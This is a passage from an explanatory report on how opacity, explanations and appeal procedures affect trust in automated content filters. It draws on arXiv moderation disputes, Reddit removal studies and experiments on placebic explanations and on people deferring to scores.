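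Logs make it easier to divide the blame fairly. If the university reruns the essay through the logged version of the filter and gets a different score, even though that version normally gives the same text the same score, the vendor's service or records may be at fault. If the score is the same but the university had set a stricter threshold than the vendor recommended, the university has to justify its choice. If the threshold was reasonable and the lecturer ignored drafts that showed how the student had written the essay, the lecturer made the mistake. But if the university gave her two minutes per case and showed her only the score, it can't reasonably blame her for missing the filter's error.

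## How opacity changes trust

An appeal procedure helps only people who think it is worth using, and an opaque filter can make them doubt that. Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a filter. A filter is trustworthy if it deserves this, because it makes few mistakes at its job and its operator corrects them. People can trust a bad filter or distrust a good one:

| | The filter deserves trust | The filter does not deserve trust |
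|---|---|---|
| People trust it | An editor relies on a detector that wrongly flags 1 in 5,000 abstracts | A teacher relies on a detector that wrongly flags half of all essays by non-native speakers |
| People distrust it | An author suspects a blacklist, but the filter gives the same result under any name | Forum members complain about a bot that removes the word "entrenched" |

A filter may deserve trust for one job and not for another. The editor's detector might do much worse on short stories.

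Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people may accept a system's advice despite reservations about it. An author who thinks arXiv's screening is unfair may still submit papers there because colleagues look for them there. A rise in submissions is therefore poor evidence that authors trust the filter.

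### What rejected authors suspect

People who get no convincing reason for a rejection often come up with their own. Reyes-Galindo reports that the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Brian Josephson accused arXiv of "blacklisting". The charge was that arXiv automatically sends papers on subjects such as cold fusion and the paranormal to general physics, if it accepts them at all. Ginsparg firmly denied that arXiv targeted particular authors, but acknowledged that the system immediately flags topics that have long "gone past their sell-by date". An author who writes only about cold fusion can't tell whether the filter is flagging his topic or his name, since either would affect all his papers. An auditor could find out by submitting the same paper under several names.

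For years, the physicist whom Reyes-Galindo calls Sisyphus had posted papers in arXiv's main category for theoretical high-energy physics. Then arXiv rejected a new one, explaining that he had been writing such papers for decades and the referee saw no point in continuing to post them. When arXiv later put his conference paper in general physics, he assumed that a frustrated gatekeeper was trying to reduce its impact, but added, "I don't know." He had some grounds for suspicion, because the reason for the earlier rejection was about his record as much as his paper.

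Helbig (2022), an astrophysicist, describes a similar case in a guest blog post. The *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, a leading journal, had accepted his cosmology paper, but arXiv moved it from astrophysics to general physics. He waited more than three months for a reason, and got one only after the cosmologist Max Tegmark threatened to complain to arXiv's sponsors. arXiv told Helbig that the paper lacked "substantiveness", but told Tegmark that the case was complicated, partly for legal reasons. Helbig concluded that arXiv puts some sound papers in general physics to placate people who submit bad ones and might otherwise sue.

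These accounts give only the authors' side. arXiv's scientific director said arXiv does not discuss decisions on individual papers with third parties, so outsiders can't compare the authors' versions with its records. Authors with a grievance are also more likely to write about arXiv than authors without one. The accounts are good evidence of what these authors came to believe, but weak evidence that arXiv had the motives they suspected.

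Helbig also reports being told that machine learning played no part in his case. His distrust came from a long silence followed by two different reasons, and human moderators can cause such distrust without any software. Garrett, a commenter on Helbig's post, suspected that he was on a "gray list" because arXiv had held his latest paper for over a week. But arXiv puts many papers on hold, so a hold alone is weak evidence of such a list.

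### Explaining a disappointing result

Kizilcec, in *How Much Information?* (2016), tested whether an explanation restores trust after a disappointing result. In an online course, 103 learners graded one another's essays, and an algorithm then adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned the learners to see only their final grade, the grade with a short explanation of the adjustment, or the grade, the explanation and the individual grades from their peers.

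Trust was the average of four answers, about how well learners understood the grading, how fair and accurate they thought it was, and how far they trusted their peers to grade fairly. These are the averages on a scale from 0 to 6:

| What learners saw | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and peers' grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

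Among learners who saw only their grade, those who were disappointed trusted the system about one standard deviation less than the others (d = 1.01). The gap disappeared when learners also saw the explanation, but returned when they were shown the grades their peers had given them as well (d = 1.08). Kizilcec suggests that the extra numbers confused people or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. Averaged over all learners, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust.

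There is only thin evidence that a moderate amount of explanation is best. The averages in the top and bottom rows come from only about 15 to 20 people each. The gap closed partly because satisfied learners who saw the explanation reported less trust than those who saw only the grade. For disappointed learners, the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 could plausibly be due to chance. One of the four questions was about understanding, so an explanation could raise the trust score just by informing people.

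For *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) messaged Reddit users a few hours after moderators or bots removed their posts, and analysed 907 responses. About 60% disagreed that the removal was fair, and 42% hadn't noticed the removal until the researchers wrote to them. Of the 849 who described their reaction, 37% did not understand why their post had been removed. Some suspected political bias. One user, who had received no notice, wrote that he "just got punished for disagreeing with the mods' personal opinions".

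Users who received an explanation were more likely to call the removal fair (β = 0.384) and slightly more likely to expect to post again (β = 0.088). These coefficients are similar to correlations, and 0 means no association. Users whose explanation told them something new also tended to see the removal as fairer. Whether they thought a person or a bot had written the explanation made no significant difference.

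The survey can't establish that the explanations caused these attitudes, because moderators who explain removals may also make fairer decisions, and clear violations are easier to explain. Only about 8% of the users contacted took part. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019), a companion study of 32 million posts, found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed, and that human explanations again did no better than automated ones.

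Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, qualify these findings with 11.8 million Reddit moderation messages from 2021 to 2025. They scored each user from 0 to 1 on how likely the user was to be complying, withdrawing or continuing to break rules. Users messaged by a bot scored 0.078 higher on compliance than those messaged from the moderation team's shared account, and 0.045 higher than those messaged from a moderator's personal account. Users messaged by a bot also withdrew less. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people take a bot's decision less personally.

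The bots' advantage may also come from getting easier cases. More than half of their messages were about account problems, such as an account too new to post, which users can often fix or wait out. The advantage remained within each type of violation, but bots may still have handled the clearer cases of each type. All the users received a message, so the results don't show how an explanation compares with silence.

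Users who received longer messages from moderators broke the rules again more often, especially after harmful or low-quality posts, though this may be because moderators write more to the worst offenders. Users who received messages explaining the reasoning behind the decision broke the rules again less often when the problem was formatting, where the rules are clear and users know what to correct. A filter without written criteria can rarely give such an explanation.

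### Explanations with nothing in them

An explanation can affect people even if it contains no information. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues asked people at a library copier to let someone go first. When the request was small, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, and 94% agreed if they were told the person was in a rush. But 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone using a copier.

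Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested how empty explanations affect trust in software. Thirty people used a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations. A second got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." A third got real ones, which described the calculation and how certain the app was.

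None of the ten people without explanations chose the salad, compared with four of the ten given empty explanations and four of the ten given real ones. The latter two groups also reported similar trust, generally higher than the group without explanations. But the groups were so small that a gap of 0 to 4 between two of them would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

Later work supports only part of this result. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people did not find empty explanations significantly more satisfying than none. But they found them about as satisfying as useful ones, although people given useful explanations scored higher on the puzzles they were solving. An operator that asks users whether they like its explanations may therefore not discover that the explanations are useless.

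Trust may also depend on who seems to be giving the explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment on content moderation in which empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. This gives operators a reason to sign automated notices with a person's name, which might raise trust without improving the decisions.

### People who benefit from the filter

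Readers, accepted authors and moderators mostly notice the work a filter saves them. arXiv's longer-serving moderators told Reyes-Galindo that their workload had noticeably fallen. One said, "I get essentially no crap on my table". He was glad because he didn't want to spend much time on moderation. Even the outsiders Reyes-Galindo consulted admitted that arXiv works well most of the time.

A low share of bad items among those that get through is real evidence that the filter does something useful, but it leaves out the acceptable items that were wrongly stopped. In the running example, the filter passes 9,526 items, of which 20 are unacceptable. If the operator rejects everything the filter flags, readers find that about 0.21% of what gets through is bad, and never see the 294 acceptable items that were stopped. If the filter stopped twice as many acceptable items, that share would rise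 only to 0.22%, so readers would not notice that twice as many authors had a legitimate complaint.

Better explanations are unlikely to change satisfied users' opinions much. In Kizilcec's experiment, among learners who got about the grade they expected, trust did not vary significantly with the amount of information they received. Satisfied users have little reason to read about the procedure. An operator that surveys only its active users will mostly hear from satisfied ones, and may mistake their satisfaction for evidence that its rejections are fair.

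### Reviewers who defer to the score

Reviewers can correct a filter's mistakes only if they sometimes disagree with it. *From Opacity to Transparency* reports eight studies of job interviews. In some of them, people evaluated candidates with the help of an AI score. These evaluators anchored on the score and discounted their own judgment, even though the score could not distinguish honest candidates from deceptive ones. Telling candidates how the evaluation worked reduced their stress and made them less likely to present themselves deceptively, but it did not stop evaluators from deferring to the score. An operator can therefore make a filter more transparent to the people it screens without improving its human review.

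A written explanation may increase this deference. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people abandoned their own answer for an AI's suggestion. Among people without AI experience who saw a text explanation, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The explanations persuaded them but barely helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones. People with AI experience did better with text, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. But with bar charts, they switched to wrong suggestions (59.0%) more often than right ones (53.0%).

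Knowing the subject gives people some protection against misleading explanations. *When AI Persuades* (2026) gave people persuasive explanations for wrong answers and asked what their trust was based on. People who cited their own knowledge rated their trust in these answers at 4.47 on average, compared with 5.76 for honest ones. The difference was much smaller among people who cited the explanation. A reviewer who knows the field and reads the paper is therefore better protected than one who reads only the filter's reasons.

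Some distrust can make reviewers more careful. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, people who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its advice (r = 0.425) and less likely to use the underlying evidence (r = −0.29). One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These are correlations, and the second is fairly weak, but an operator that tries to maximise its reviewers' trust may lead them to check less.

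Operators may also use a language model as the reviewer. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to judge forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without fluent explanations. Over five experiments and 2,730 judgments, the explanations never improved accuracy. In one task, the models estimated how far off a forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the data and attribution scores, and 39.2% when they also had a written explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

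In some of the experiments, explanations raised the models' confidence, and irrelevant text had much the same effect. Explanations also made the models less likely to flag unreliable forecasts based on abnormal data. Both models are old as of late 2026, and the results may not apply to people. An operator can run the same test on its own reviewing model by giving it flagged items with the real explanation, with an explanation written for a different item, and with no explanation. If the first two produce the same decisions, the model isn't using the explanation's content.

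### When transparency lowers trust

Transparency sometimes raises trust, as many operators and regulators assume. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people used software that searches for good settings by trial and error. Rules, pictures and written explanations all raised their overall trust scores above the baseline. People interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) widely agreed that a lack of transparency erodes users' trust.

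An accurate explanation of a bad filter should lower trust. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared models that used a protected characteristic directly with models that used a proxy for it. When the bias was direct, explanations alone made people less likely to feel that the system worked well. When the bias came through a proxy, explanations alone made the model seem more predictable, and trust often changed only when people also received a full disclosure of the bias.

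The style filter arXiv used in 2016 could have the second problem. An author who learns that her use of "the" counted against her may think the rule is odd but neutral. She would judge it differently if she also knew that how often authors use "the" varies with their native language. An operator can therefore describe the features accurately and still leave out the fact that matters most to the people affected.

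Explanations can reduce people's trust in a filter, even when the filter is accurate. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) tested text classifiers that were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Explanations never raised the trust people reported, and they lowered it for the best classifier. That classifier's faithful explanations reflected statistical patterns instead of reasons a person would give, so they may have seemed strange. Any filter that relies on many weak signals is likely to have the same problem.

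An operator that wants only to be trusted could make its explanations more plausible instead of more accurate. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) warns that people who come to trust a language model through facile explanations may ask for fewer explanations later. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving people supporting explanations when their trust is low, so that they don't dismiss good advice. That makes sense if the filter is usually right, but if it is usually wrong, their low trust is justified and the operator shouldn't try to raise it.

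### A good record and a working appeal

People often rely on surgeons and pilots without understanding how they work, and *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* argues that trust can likewise substitute for an explanation nobody can give. On this view, an operator should spend less effort on explaining its filter and more on showing that the filter is competent and that it corrects mistakes.

Experiments suggest that a good record matters for trust. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports large randomised experiments in which people's trust depended on both the stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. In the study of text classifiers, people did not trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong, whatever explanation they were given. Explanations mattered more for the classifier with middling accuracy, where people's behaviour showed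 the most trust when the explanations were faithful and the most distrust when they were random.

In those experiments, though, people could see how often the model was right. A rejected author sees only one decision, so she depends on the operator's published figures, and operators can choose flattering ones. An operator could advertise that it found no misses among 300 passed items, although its filter might miss a third of all unacceptable items. A published record is a good reason to trust a filter only if someone independent drew the sample and checked the labels.

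The case for appeals relies more on testimony than on experiments. One person interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* complained about TikTok: "You click a button to appeal, and what happens after that, you don't know." Helbig's demands included concrete reasons and an outside body that could overrule arXiv. The mathematician John Baez, who hosted his post, thought arXiv limited its appeals to avoid endless arguments with cranks. He understood that reason but said the limits left some perfectly good authors with no effective appeal. None of the experiments described here compared a working appeal with a better explanation, so it isn't known which would do more for trust.

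There is still a good argument for putting a filter's record and the appeal process ahead of its explanations. A language model can write a plausible explanation for any decision, good or bad. It is much harder for a bad filter to do well on an independent sample, or for its operator to keep winning appeals before an outside body. Authors still need reasons in order to appeal, but an operator shouldn't judge those reasons by how much trust they create.

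A better test is whether the explanations help people place more trust in the more accurate filter. An auditor could show one group decisions and explanations from a filter whose flags are wrong 5% of the time, and show another group the same kind of material from a filter whose flags are wrong 40% of the time. If both groups report the same trust, the explanations aren't helping people tell the filters apart. She could then tell each group its filter's independently measured error rate and see whether their levels of trust then differ.
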